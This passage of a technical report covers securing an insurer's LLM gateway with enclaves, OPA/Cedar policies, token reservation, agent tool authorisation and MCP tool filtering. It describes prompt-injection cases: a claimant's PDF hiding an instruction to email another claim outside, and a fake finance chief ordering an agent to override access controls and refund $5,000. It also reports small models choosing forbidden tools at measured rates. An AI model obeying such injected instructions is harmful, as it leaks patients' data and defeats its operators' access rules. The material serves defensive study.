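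The gateway's operator is especially well placed to carry out such attacks, because all the traffic passes through the operator's host and the operator can send its own prompts through the same accounts to train a classifier. The enclave is the best place for a defence, because the operator cannot turn off padding that is part of the measured code. Xie and colleagues have not yet built this padding.

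Meanwhile, the insurer can turn off streaming for medical summaries. An observer would then see one large response instead of hundreds of small ones, but could still see its total size and timing. In Wang and Tian's live test, the first byte arrived after about 1.3 seconds and the whole answer after about 3.3. A handler would therefore wait roughly two seconds longer to start reading.

### Account data and signed records

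AEGIS exposes to the host each request's client, provider account and token count, and whether the request failed. An operator could tell from this that one claims team had suddenly started sending long documents.

Wang and Tian's records contain the route, the token counts, the charge and hashes of the request and answer. Like hashed staff numbers, these hashes can be reversed by guessing when there are few possible inputs. If the claims service used a fixed template in which only the diagnosis varied, anyone with the record could try every diagnosis until the hash matched. The insurer should therefore treat the records as confidential. Mixing a secret random value into each hash would also prevent such guesses, as long as the operator never learned the value.

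### The provider, the verifier and the hardware

Neither gateway design protects the insurer from a dishonest provider. The provider still receives the prompt as plaintext and could store it or answer with a cheaper model. AEGIS would also deliver the result of a prompt injection unaltered.

MemTrust replaces names and other identifying details with placeholders inside the TEE, such as "[PERSON_1]" for "John Smith", and restores them in the answer. This reduces what an outside provider learns, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the provider may still infer the missing details from the rest of the text. A rare diagnosis, for example, might be enough to identify a patient.

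The enclave identifies the provider by an ordinary public certificate, so AEGIS would accept one that a certificate authority had issued to an attacker in the provider's name. Pinning the provider's key in the image would prevent this, but every routine key change would then stop requests until the operator built and published a new image.

All three systems also depend on software at the client. Standard web libraries cannot check a quote, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so each application needs a sidecar or a special library. An intruder who can change the approved measurement in the sidecar can make it accept any enclave, and a developer may bypass the sidecar if it blocks all requests after an update. The insurer should let the claims service reach the gateway only through the sidecar and should restrict who can change the measurement.

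Both gateway designs assume that the hardware is secure. The physical attacks described in the previous section targeted Intel and AMD processors, which affects MemTrust directly because its prototype runs on AMD's SEV-SNP. In Nitro Enclaves, according to Zhou and colleagues, Amazon's hypervisor signs the measurements instead of the processor. An AWS customer who operates a gateway cannot look inside its enclave, but the insurer still has to trust Amazon not to look inside.

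## How OPA and Cedar decide a request

Certificates, tokens and attestation results give the gateway facts about a caller, but the insurer still needs a rule that uses those facts to allow or deny a request. Programmers often write such rules as if-statements inside the application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) names three problems with this: the nested conditions are easy to get wrong, an auditor has to read the program to find them, and every new rule means changing the program. With policy-as-code, the rules are in separate files, and the gateway makes one call to a policy engine.

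Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar are two common open-source policy engines. OPA evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. According to Open Policy Agent's *Introduction*, Styra created OPA, which is now a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, and its uses include API gateways. Amazon Web Services created Cedar, which is both a language and an engine, and uses it in its own products. Both engines treat a prompt to a language model like any other request.

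### What goes into a decision

Cedar describes a request in four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what they want to do it to, and the context is any other relevant information, such as the time. The decision depends only on these four parts, the policies and any stored data about the principal and resource. Rego doesn't require a request to have particular parts, but the insurer can use the same four.

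Neither engine can check whether its inputs are true, so the gateway has to know where each one came from.

| Input | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (the claims service) | Name in the client certificate | Verified in the TLS handshake |
| Claims handler | Fields of a signed login token | Verified once the gateway has checked the signature, audience and expiry time |
| Action (sending a medical record) | Label that the claims service attaches to the prompt | Asserted by the client |
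| Resource (the destination model) | The router's choice, looked up in the gateway's configuration | Known to the gateway |
| Attestation of the caller's server | Signed result from the verifier | Verified if it is recent and tied to the key in the caller's certificate |
| Tokens used today | The gateway's own counter | Known to the gateway |
| Tokens this request may use | The gateway's count of the prompt plus an output limit that it enforces | Known to the gateway |

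The label is the weak point, because if a bug makes the claims service label a hospital report as ordinary text, either engine will apply the wrong rule. The gateway can reduce this risk by treating every prompt from the claims service as a medical record unless it is labelled otherwise, so that a missing label leads to the stricter rule. The insurer could also split the claims service in two, with one certificate for summarising records and another for drafting letters, and let the certificate determine the action. Mislabelling a report would then no longer let the summarising program send it to the provider, but a handler could still paste a diagnosis into a letter.

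### One rule in two languages

The insurer's rule is that the claims service may send medical records only to the self-hosted model, only from an attested server and only within a daily budget of two million tokens. In Rego it could look like this:

```
package gateway

default allow := false

allow if {
    permitted
    not forbidden
}

permitted if {
    input.principal.id == "spiffe://insurer.example/ns/claims/sa/claims-service"
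    input.action == "SendMedicalRecord"
    input.resource.selfHosted == true
    input.context.attested == true
    input.context.tokensUsed + input.context.tokensAsked <= 2000000
}

forbidden if {
    input.action == "SendMedicalRecord"
    not input.resource.selfHosted
}
```

The gateway sends OPA a document called `input` with its query. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that every line inside a rule's braces must hold for the rule to succeed. If two rules have the same name, only one of them has to succeed.

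The Cedar version needs two policies:

```
permit (
    principal == Service::"spiffe://insurer.example/ns/claims/sa/claims-service",
    action == Action::"SendMedicalRecord",
    resource
)
when {
    resource.selfHosted &&
    context.attested &&
    context.tokensUsed + context.tokensAsked <= 2000000
};

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"SendMedicalRecord",
    resource
)
unless { resource has selfHosted && resource.selfHosted };
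```

Each policy begins with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The part in parentheses limits who and what the policy applies to, and the conditions follow. The `forbid` policy names no principal, so it covers every program at the insurer.

### Two requests, line by line

Suppose the claims service has used 1,400,000 tokens today and wants a summary of a hospital report that will need up to 9,000 more. The router first picks the records model. Later that day, the records model is down and a carelessly written fallback list points to the provider's model. To keep the comparison simple, suppose the counter is still at the same value.

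| Line | Records model | Provider's model |
|---|---|---|
| The principal is the claims service | True | True |
| The action is sending a medical record | True | True |
| The model is self-hosted | True | False |
| The server has passed attestation | True | True |
| 1,409,000 ≤ 2,000,000 | True | True |
| Permission (`permitted` or `permit`) | Applies | Does not apply |
| Prohibition (`forbidden` or `forbid`) | Does not apply | Applies |
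| Decision | Allow | Deny |

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` applies and no `forbid` does. It denies everything else, including requests that no policy applies to. Cedar would therefore block the use of the provider's model for medical records even without the `forbid`.

The `forbid` matters when somebody adds another rule. If a colleague writes a broad `permit` that lets the claims service use every model for every purpose, that `permit` applies to the second request, but the `forbid` overrides it and Cedar still denies the request. In Rego, this protection is only a convention. The prohibition still holds if the colleague adds a second `permitted` rule, but a second `allow` rule would succeed by itself and bypass `forbidden`, because Rego attaches no special meaning to the names `allow` and `forbidden`.

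The second request also shows that the gateway has to query the engine before every attempt at a new destination, not just once per prompt.

The gateway must also help enforce the budget, because the engine only compares the numbers it receives. If the counter is at 1,995,000 and two requests for 4,000 tokens each arrive together, the engine approves both, calculating a total of 1,999,000 each time, and the claims service ends the day over budget at 2,003,000. The gateway can prevent this by reserving the tokens when it requests a decision and returning the unused ones afterwards.

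### When a value is missing

In Rego, an expression that refers to a missing value is undefined, and so is a rule whose conditions never all hold. Without the `default` line in the policy above, OPA would return no result for the second request instead of `false`. A gateway that blocked requests only when it received `false` would then forward the record. Styra's *Rego Keyword* presents `default` as the remedy for this case. The gateway should also forward a request only if the answer is exactly `true`.

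An undefined value does no harm in a permission, because the permission fails, but it can be dangerous in a prohibition. If the last line of `forbidden` were `input.resource.selfHosted != true` and the gateway omitted that field, the comparison would be undefined and the prohibition would not apply. The version with `not` succeeds whether the field is false or missing.

The Open Policy Agent documentation describes a subtler case, in which a rule produces an error message when a user's location is not on a list. The rule builds the message from the user's name with the `sprintf` function, so if the name is missing, it produces no message even when the location is not on the list. A gateway that blocked requests only when it received such a message would let this user in.

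Cedar raises an error when a policy reads a missing attribute. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) states that the engine then ignores that policy. This is safe for a `permit`, but ignoring a `forbid` can let through a request it was meant to block. The insurer's `forbid` therefore checks `resource has selfHosted` first, so a missing attribute counts as "not self-hosted".

Cedar's validator catches many of these mistakes before deployment by comparing the policies with a schema, which lists the types of principal and resource, their attributes and the permitted actions. The validator rejects any policy that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it is present. The gateway must supply required attributes every time. Cedar returns its decision with a list of any policies that failed with an error, and it is safer for the gateway to refuse the request if that list is not empty.

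### What each language can express and prove

Rego can do more than Cedar. It can search through lists, follow links between records and add up values, so a Rego rule could compute the total tokens used by all the programs in a department. Cedar has no general loops, so the gateway would have to compute that total and pass it in.

Cedar's designers left these features out so that they could promise more about the rest. The comparison below is theirs.

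| | Rego | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Allow and deny | The author defines them | Built in, with deny as the default |
| Running time | Usually polynomial, exponential at worst | Usually linear, quadratic at worst |
| Check against a schema | Available, without a proof that it catches what it should | Available, with a machine-checked proof |
| Whether two policies always agree | No general method exists for languages of this family | A solver can decide it |

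Cutler and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved, among other things, that a matching `forbid` always overrides a `permit`, that a request without a matching `permit` is always denied, and that the engine's shortcut for skipping irrelevant policies never changes the result. These proofs apply only to the model. The engine is a separate Rust program, so its developers test it by running both on large numbers of random inputs and comparing the answers. By 2024 this testing had found nearly two dozen bugs.

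The restrictions also make automated analysis possible. A tool translates Cedar policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which looks for values that make the formulas true. The insurer could use this analysis to check whether the policies allow any request that sends a medical record to a model that is not self-hosted. If the solver finds none, the policies rule out every such request, including those nobody thought to test. In the 2024 experiments, translating and solving each query took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

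If a policy fails the check, the solver returns an example of a request that shows the failure. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) show this with a music-sharing app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When they deleted the embargo rule by hand, the solver returned a request in which the producer, who was not in the band, downloaded an embargoed track. A developer can see from that request which rule is missing.

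The solver does not check whether attributes are accurate. If an administrator incorrectly marks the provider's model as self-hosted in the gateway's configuration, the records leave the company even though the proof still holds.

### Bundles, decision logs and partial evaluation

OPA includes more than Cedar does of what an organisation needs to run a policy on many servers. Each copy of OPA downloads a bundle, an archive of rules and data, at intervals, so all the gateways can follow the same policy without a restart. A decision log records the input and result of every decision. The gateway should leave the prompt out of the input, or the log will also store medical records. Cedar is primarily a library, so an insurer that builds it into a gateway has to arrange policy distribution and logging separately.

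OPA can also evaluate a policy before it has all the inputs, which is called partial evaluation. When the claims service opens a connection, the gateway already has one input, the principal. OPA can fill in the principal and return a shorter policy with only the conditions on the action, model, attestation and budget. The gateway then evaluates the shorter policy for each prompt. This helps most when the full policy has many rules about other callers. The gateway has to discard the shorter policy whenever a new bundle arrives.

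### The 2024 timings

Cutler and colleagues timed Cedar, OPA and OpenFGA, a relationship-based permissions engine, on three sample applications: a document store, a code-hosting site and a to-do list. For each application, they generated 200 datasets of each size and ran 500 random requests against each dataset. They checked that all the engines gave the same answers. The measurements leave out network traffic and the time to load the policies and data.

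Averaged over all sizes, Cedar's median time was 42.8 to 80.8 times shorter than OPA's. The gap grew with the amount of data, for example in the document store.

| Users, groups, documents and folders (of each) | OPA, median | Cedar, median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 µs | 4 µs |
| 50 | 676 µs | 5 µs |

All three applications have nested groups or folders, and Cedar has a built-in operator for checking membership in them. Rego does not, so the Rego test policies searched the groups afresh for each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application computes the memberships in advance. The insurer's rule has no nested groups, so the gap would probably be smaller. The tests also come from Cedar's developers and used Cedar 3.0.1 and OPA 0.61.0, which newer releases have since replaced.

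Speed is a poor reason to choose one engine over the other for an LLM gateway. With 50 items of each kind, OPA made 99% of its decisions on the document store within about 1.9 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes seconds to answer.

### Correct rules, wrong decisions

Several kinds of failure leave the rule intact and still produce the wrong decision.

Stale data is the most common problem. If OPA downloads a bundle every minute, a program that the insurer removes from the rules at 10:00 may keep its access until 10:01. If the bundle server is down, OPA keeps using its last copy, and the program keeps its access until somebody notices. The insurer can put a timestamp in the bundle and write the rules to refuse access to medical records when the timestamp is too old. The gateway should likewise set `attested` to true only if the attestation result is recent.

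A rule can also be written so that it never matches. Misspelling `selfHosted` as `selfhosted` in a Rego permission leaves the field undefined and stops the claims service from working, so somebody reports it within minutes. But if `SendMedicalRecord` is misspelled in a prohibition, the prohibition never applies and nobody complains. Cedar's validator rejects names that are not in the schema and warns about policies that can never apply. With Rego, the insurer depends more on tests to catch these mistakes.

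The opposite mistake is a rule that matches too easily. Suppose the gateway sends OPA the whole list of permitted destinations, and the author wants to make sure that the provider's model is not among them:

```
some d in input.destinations
d != "provider-model"
```

These lines succeed if any destination on the list differs from the provider's model, so a list with both the records model and the provider's model passes. Octopus Deploy's *Exploring Rego* includes `!=` in a loop among the language's common pitfalls. The policy should have used `not "provider-model" in input.destinations`.

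A good rule can fail if the gateway trusts the client's data. For example, if the gateway copies the client's whole JSON request into `input`, any caller could add `"attested": true` and pass. The gateway should build the input from its own values and keep the client's claims under a separate name, such as `client_label`, so that anyone reading the policy can see which conditions depend on what the client claims.

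A policy protects a function only if the gateway requests a decision before running it. The LiteLLM flaw that let any user change the running configuration was a missing check of this kind, and even a perfect Rego policy for prompts would not have prevented it. The safest arrangement is to call the engine from code that every request must pass through, and to refuse requests to any route without a rule. A test can then call every route on the gateway, including the administrative ones, and confirm that each call appears in the decision log.

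### A unit test and a staged rollout

OPA can run tests written in Rego. These two cover the requests from the table:

```
package gateway_test

import data.gateway

report := {
    "principal": {"id": "spiffe://insurer.example/ns/claims/sa/claims-service"},
    "action": "SendMedicalRecord",
    "resource": {"selfHosted": true},
    "context": {"attested": true, "tokensUsed": 1400000, "tokensAsked": 9000}
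}

test_records_model_allowed if {
    gateway.allow with input as report
}

test_provider_model_denied if {
    changed := object.union(report, {"resource": {"selfHosted": false}})
    not gateway.allow with input as changed
}
```

The second test alone would prove little, because a policy that denied everything would pass it. The two tests differ in only one field, so if both pass, that field changed the decision. The insurer should add a similar pair for attestation and another for the budget, plus a test for each field with that field missing. It also needs a test with a second, broader `permitted` rule in place, because `permitted` already fails in the denial test above, so the request would be denied even if `forbidden` were broken.

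A new policy can block every claims handler at once, so the insurer should introduce it in stages.

1. Run the tests and the language's own checker on every proposed change, and have a second person review it.
2. Replay last week's decision log through the old and new policies and examine every request that gets a different answer.
3. Run the new policy in shadow mode, in which the gateway logs its decisions but enforces those of the old one.
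4. Enforce the new policy on one copy of the gateway, then on the others, and keep the previous bundle ready.

Replay and shadow mode are good at finding legitimate requests that the new policy would block, but much worse at finding access that it grants by mistake. If the change lets the marketing department send medical records and nobody in marketing has ever tried, the logs will show no difference. With Cedar, the insurer can use the solver to look for any request that the new policy allows and the old one denied, whereas with Rego somebody has to think of the case and write a test for it.

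### Policies written by language models

Developers increasingly ask language models to write their access rules. Three studies from 2026 find that even valid policies often get the meaning wrong.

In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave models a written requirement and a Cedar schema for each of 375 invented scenarios, then used a solver to check whether the resulting policy allowed every request it should and no others. Vatsa and colleagues compared policies for 200 requirements with reference versions. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models infer the intended rules from the code, comments and documentation of 228 software projects, then tested the resulting policies with individual requests.

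| Study and method | Valid policies | Correct by the study's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers: GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 97.9% | 33.6% of policies |
| Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers: Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 100% | 30.7% of policies |
| Vatsa and colleagues: GPT-6 Luna, direct generation | Not listed separately | 66.0% of policies |
| Vatsa and colleagues: GPT-6 Luna, with reviewed checks and solver feedback | Not listed separately | 89.0% of policies |
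| Mostofa and colleagues: Cedar, after repair | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% of test requests |
| Mostofa and colleagues: Rego, after repair | 99–100% | 76.3–80.2% of test requests |

The last column mixes two measures, and none of its figures is a general error rate. In the first four rows, a policy counts as wrong if it gets even one case wrong. The scenarios and checks differed, so the gap between 34% and 66% probably doesn't mean that GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper model, writes better policies than GPT-6 Astra.

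The checks can be wrong too. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers generated theirs automatically, and a requirement may have had more than one reasonable reading. Mostofa and colleagues had a different model write the test requests, then reviewed 390 of them by hand and found 3% to 9% faulty, depending on the language.

Human-written policies are a weak standard of comparison, because 55.7% of the developers' own Cedar statements and 52.7% of their Rego policies in the same projects failed the language's checker. Some of these failures may be harmless. In one project that used OpenFGA, four files failed only because a small configuration file was missing.

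A typical error is an exception that allows too much. In an example from Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, a company lets its finance managers pay invoices only in business hours and only if the invoices have been approved. Managers on the company network may pay unapproved invoices, but still only in business hours. Cedar accepts a separate `permit` for requests from the network, which seems a natural way to write the exception, but this rule also lets managers on the network pay invoices at midnight.

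Models also leave out conditions. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) adds a check for this in Rego. If the written requirement contains a phrase such as "their own records" or "pending" and the generated rule has no matching condition on ownership or status, the system sends the rule back to the model.

Specific feedback helps a model correct a policy far more than just asking it to try again. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers trained a small model that got 42.9% of the scenarios right. Telling it only that a policy had failed and asking again added 2 percentage points, while showing it the failed checks and the solver's examples raised the score to 64.0%. In a test by Mostofa and colleagues, a model repaired 49 of 51 invalid policies when given the checker's error message, but none when given three valid policies from other projects instead.

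Such feedback depends on someone correctly stating what the policy should do. In the music app, "band member" could be read as a role attached to the user, which would let a member of any band download the album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this mistake, because every check uses the same vocabulary. At the insurer, a "claims handler" role could similarly give every handler access to every patient.

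Tests that a model derives from the same material as the policy may repeat the policy's mistake. In one photo-sharing project, the developers' policy let a single named user see a public album, while the models' versions let in any logged-in user. Mostofa and colleagues count this as a sensible generalisation, and all 16 test requests were consistent with it. If the developers had meant to admit only that user, the tests would not have caught the error.

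In *Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model decided complex smart-home requests as they arrived, and OPA checked the result. The best model decided 88% of requests correctly. At that rate, a gateway with 10,000 requests a day would make 1,200 wrong decisions daily. Newer models would probably do better, but a model may still give different answers to the same request, which makes its decisions hard to test or audit.

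The insurer can more safely use a model to draft permissions if a person writes the `forbid` that keeps medical records away from the provider, and the insurer stores it in a separate file that the drafting model cannot change. A faulty `permit` from that model could still let the wrong department use the records model, but in Cedar it could not override the `forbid`.

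## Authorising prompts, tool calls and agents

A policy engine can evaluate a request only after the gateway has identified its action and resource. The database query `SELECT diagnosis FROM claims WHERE id = 4471` names the operation, table, column and row, so the database can check every part before it reads anything. If a claims handler asks a model for the same information with "What did the hospital find in the Miller case?", a program must work out which claim, system and fields the question refers to before any rule can apply.

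*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes a separate permission check for each of these, all outside the model. The check on the claim has to come before the system asks any clarifying question. If there are two claimants called Miller, asking the handler which one they mean reveals that the other claim exists. If a question covers both the medical report, which the handler may read, and the payment history, which they may not, the system has to refuse, answer only the permitted part and say so, or ask for a narrower question.

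The gateway also can't calculate the cost of a prompt in advance, because that depends on the length of the answer. The answer may lead to actions if the model is part of an agent. An agent is a program that lets a model choose and call tools, such as a claims lookup or an email sender, and feeds the results back until the task is finished. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and concluded that authorisation should be decided at each tool call rather than granted broadly at the start of a session, when the model's later actions can't be predicted.

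### Exact rules and fallible classifiers

Some conditions in a policy have a definite answer that the gateway can look up. Others depend on what the text means.

| Question | Source of the answer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and region? | The gateway's configuration | Exact if the configuration is right |
| Which tool? | The name in the tool call | Exact |
| Is there enough budget? | The gateway's counter | Exact if the gateway reserves tokens |
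| Does the text contain medical information? | A classifier | Sometimes wrong |
| Is the caller trying to misuse the data? | A classifier | Often a matter of judgement |

A classifier here is a model that reads the prompt and returns a score, such as 0.93 for "medical". The gateway can pass the score to OPA or Cedar like any other input, and the policy can set a threshold.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting document-search systems, cites a guardrail that caught every attack in its test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless inputs. At that rate, 10,000 harmless prompts a day would produce 150 false alarms. The test did not include attacks adapted to the guardrail. Attackers who knew how a different detector worked got up to about 96% of their malicious documents past it.

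The insurer should therefore use a classifier only to make decisions stricter. If a letter-drafting prompt scores high for medical content, the gateway can send it to the records model instead of the provider's. A false alarm then does little harm, since the internal model still writes the letter. If the classifier fails to spot a diagnosis in a prompt, the insurer is no worse off than without the classifier. A low score should never override the label or certificate that marks a prompt as a medical record.

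*Privacy Conductor* (2026) avoids classifiers. Its gate sits between the model and the document store and checks the user's role and their relationship to the person in the document, under a policy written by an accountable authority. The gate never reads the request text, so the wording of a request can't affect its decision. However, it also can't detect a diagnosis that a handler has pasted into a letter.

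### Reserving tokens before a request

An output limit lets the gateway bound a request's cost before sending it. *BOSS* (2026), which spends a fixed token budget on repeated attempts at a problem, uses this rule:

`used so far + prompt tokens + output limit ≤ budget`

This is enough when requests run one after another. When they overlap, "used so far" must also include everything the unfinished requests might still use.

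Suppose the claims service has used 1,958,000 of its two million tokens when four handlers request summaries at the same moment. Each prompt has 12,000 tokens and an output limit of 4,000, so each request could use up to 16,000. Each answer actually takes 1,000 tokens, so each request uses 13,000.

If the gateway only checks the counter, all four requests pass and together use 52,000 tokens, so the day's total reaches 2,010,000. If the gateway reserves the maximum and settles afterwards, the same requests run as follows.

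| Event | Counter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A reserves 16,000 | 1,974,000 | Allow |
| B reserves 16,000 | 1,990,000 | Allow |
| C asks for 16,000 | Would be 2,006,000 | Wait |
| A and B finish and return 3,000 each | 1,984,000 | |
| C reserves 16,000 | 2,000,000 | Allow |
| C finishes and returns 3,000 | 1,997,000 | |
| D asks for 16,000 | Would be 2,013,000 | Deny |

The gateway must check the counter and add the reservation in a single step, or two requests could still both pass the check before either updates the counter. If the insurer runs several copies of the gateway, they need a shared counter.

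In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) produced the overspend with real calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. Three calls ran at once under a cap of 60 cost units, and each used 23. Without reservations, all three passed the check and together used 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units per call, the program never exceeded the cap. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the fault works but not how often it occurs in practice.

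Reserving budget for each call at its estimated cost leaves some of the budget idle. Two of Khan's calls would have fitted under the cap at their actual cost, but the cap had room for only one reservation. Khan's default estimates were a median of 2.5 times the actual cost. Counting with the model's own tokenizer brought the ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

Khan also tested LiteLLM's budgets with an agent stuck in a retry loop. LiteLLM checked spending after each call returned, so the agent exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. In the same study, Khan collected 63 confirmed overruns from public issue trackers. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. Khan searched for failures, so the collection doesn't show how common overruns are.

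An output limit may not cover everything the provider bills. Khan warns that reasoning models can use hidden tokens beyond the limit, so the insurer should also set the provider's own cap on reasoning. The gateway may also be unable to determine the true cost if a connection breaks partway through an answer. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, releases a reservation only if the call certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear, it charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement.

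### The confused deputy

A budget limits how much an agent can do, but not on whose behalf it acts. The classic failure is the confused deputy, which Hardy described in 1988. In the original case, retold in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory that also held the billing file. A user asked the compiler to save its debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file.

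Suppose the insurer turns the claims service into an agent with tools for reading claims and sending email. A claimant submits a PDF containing a hidden instruction to look up claim 4472 and email it to an outside address. The model follows the instruction, and the claims service makes both calls. Its certificate is genuine, its attestation is recent, and the policy allows it to read claims and send email. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

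Sender-constrained tokens don't help here because the rightful holder of the key is making the calls. An insider can exploit the same weakness without any hidden text. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that lacks a permission can also ask another agent that has it, and developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

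### User identity, narrow tokens and approval

The insurer can pass the handler's identity along with each tool call, so that the claims database applies the handler's permissions instead of the agent's. OAuth's Token Exchange standard supports this with a token that can name both the user and the program acting for them. Applying the handler's permissions would stop the salary request. But an injected instruction can still make the agent access any claim the handler may open, and an overnight batch job has no handler whose identity it could pass.

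A token can also be limited to one task, such as reading claim 4471 for the next two minutes. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a trusted component turns the user's authorisation into a grant that covers the purpose, the permitted operations and the places data may go. An agent that delegates part of the work can narrow the grant it passes on but never widen it. A monitor outside the model checks every operation that moves data. The scope has to come from a trusted source, such as the claim open on the handler's screen, because if the model chose it after reading the PDF, the attacker could use the PDF to set it.

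The third option is to have a person approve risky calls. The table applies each control by itself to four instructions that an attacker could hide in the PDF for claim 4471.

| Hidden instruction | Handler's identity | Token to read claim 4471 | Approval for every email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claim the handler may not open | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Read another claim the handler may open | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
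| Email claim 4471 to an outsider | Allowed if the handler may send email | Blocked | Depends on the handler noticing |
| Leave a diagnosis out of the summary | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Approval is useful only if the handler reads the approval prompt, and a handler who sees 50 a day will probably stop reading them. The prompt should show the exact recipient and attachment rather than the model's description of them, and the approval should cover only that call.

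*When Answering Is Administering* (2026) examines coding agents in which a reply to a permission prompt can rewrite the agent's standing rules. A developer who clicks "always allow" during one task may be changing policy for every later task. The paper proposes labelling each rule with the class of its author and letting an update delete or replace only rules with the same label, so that a reply to a prompt can't remove an administrator's rule.

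Agents that keep approvals in their own memory create another risk. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested a filter that kept an approval only if it cited a person entitled to give it. The remaining memory still wrongly authorised 149 of 2,772 requests (5.4%). A record can name the right person and still misstate what they approved, for how long, or whether they later withdrew it. The insurer should keep approvals in the policy system, with exact fields for scope, duration and withdrawal, and stop a running agent when someone revokes its permission.

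### Filtering tools outside the model

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent ask a server for a list of tools and then call them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) tested whether telling a model which tools it may use is adequate access control.

Uppala assembled 507 tools from services such as Stripe and GitHub and tagged each with a domain, such as payments or analytics. Uppala then gave three models 200 tasks designed to get them to use a tool from a forbidden domain. Some tasks named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some included a claim of special authority, and some hid the operation behind a harmless first step. The model had between 71 and 182 tools available at once and had to call one.

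The tests compared three conditions: no restriction, a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, and a proxy that removed forbidden tools from the list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No restriction | Prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

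Claims of special authority were the most effective attacks. When someone posing as the finance chief told an analytics agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 to override the access controls and refund $5,000, the agent chose the refund tool. Without restrictions, the model complied in 96% of such tasks.

These rates probably overstate the danger with stronger models. All three models are small by the standards of late 2026, and Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt. The test also forced the models to call a tool, so they couldn't decline. In a separate test without that requirement, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy, even when the prompt was the only restriction. The requests were different, but the result suggests that forcing a tool call explains part of the 11.5%.

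The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token and returns only tools from the permitted domains. It checks the domain again when the agent makes a call, so the proxy refuses calls to hidden tools even if the model invents or copies their names. The study counts only calls to tools outside the permitted domains. The proxy blocks all of these by design, so its 0% result would hold for any model, provided that the tags are correct, nobody has forged the token and every call goes through the proxy. The median delay was about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine.

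The same definition leaves out the misuse of permitted tools. A payments agent needs the refund tool, so the proxy would let it refund $5,000 to an attacker. In the test with free choice, Llama 3.1 8B still called a permitted tool for 71% of the requests that none of its tools could satisfy.

An agent can also do harm with a permitted tool when there is no attacker. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents in a retail setting where two customers matched the same search. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked their data. Showing the agent every match reduced both errors. A safer version of the lookup took the user's street and checked it on the server, so the agent did not have to choose between the records. But anyone who knows the street can pass that check, so the insurer would still need to authenticate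 the customer.

The LLM gateway can remove forbidden tools from a request and inspect the tool calls in a response, but the agent executes those calls elsewhere. The insurer therefore also needs to enforce the rules in front of the claims database and the email server, in case an agent reaches them without going through the gateway.

### Permissions that expire with the attestation

A tool filter restricts the agent but doesn't check the server that runs the tool. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where someone replaces a remote tool server, or rolls it back to a vulnerable version, after the agent has received its OAuth token. The token would still be valid, so the system requires each sensitive call to have a lease that combines a narrow permission with recent attestation of the server.

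1. The agent's host software sets the limits of the call, including the tool, the object, the allowed parameters and any other services the tool may contact.
2. A verifier checks evidence from the server that is due to run the tool and signs the result with an expiry time.
3. A lease issuer checks the OAuth token and the verifier's result, then signs a short-lived lease. The lease works only with the caller's private key, on that server and within those limits.
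4. A gate in front of the tool checks the token, the lease, proof of the caller's key, the age of the attestation and the details of the call. If any check fails, the tool doesn't run.

A lease to update claim 4471 would therefore not work for claim 4472, on another server or from another caller.

Ding and colleagues tested five levels of protection against six kinds of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool or adding a step to a chain of calls. They repeated each case ten times. The last column gives the 95th-percentile delay for normal calls.

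| Protection | Kinds of misuse blocked | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token only | 0 of 6 | 12.2 ms |
| Attestation when the agent connects | 0 of 6 | 17.3 ms |
| Rules on tools, objects and order of calls | 5 of 6 | 11.1 ms |
| Narrow permission without attestation | 4 of 6 | 11.6 ms |
| Full ACLE-MCP | 6 of 6 | 15.3 ms |

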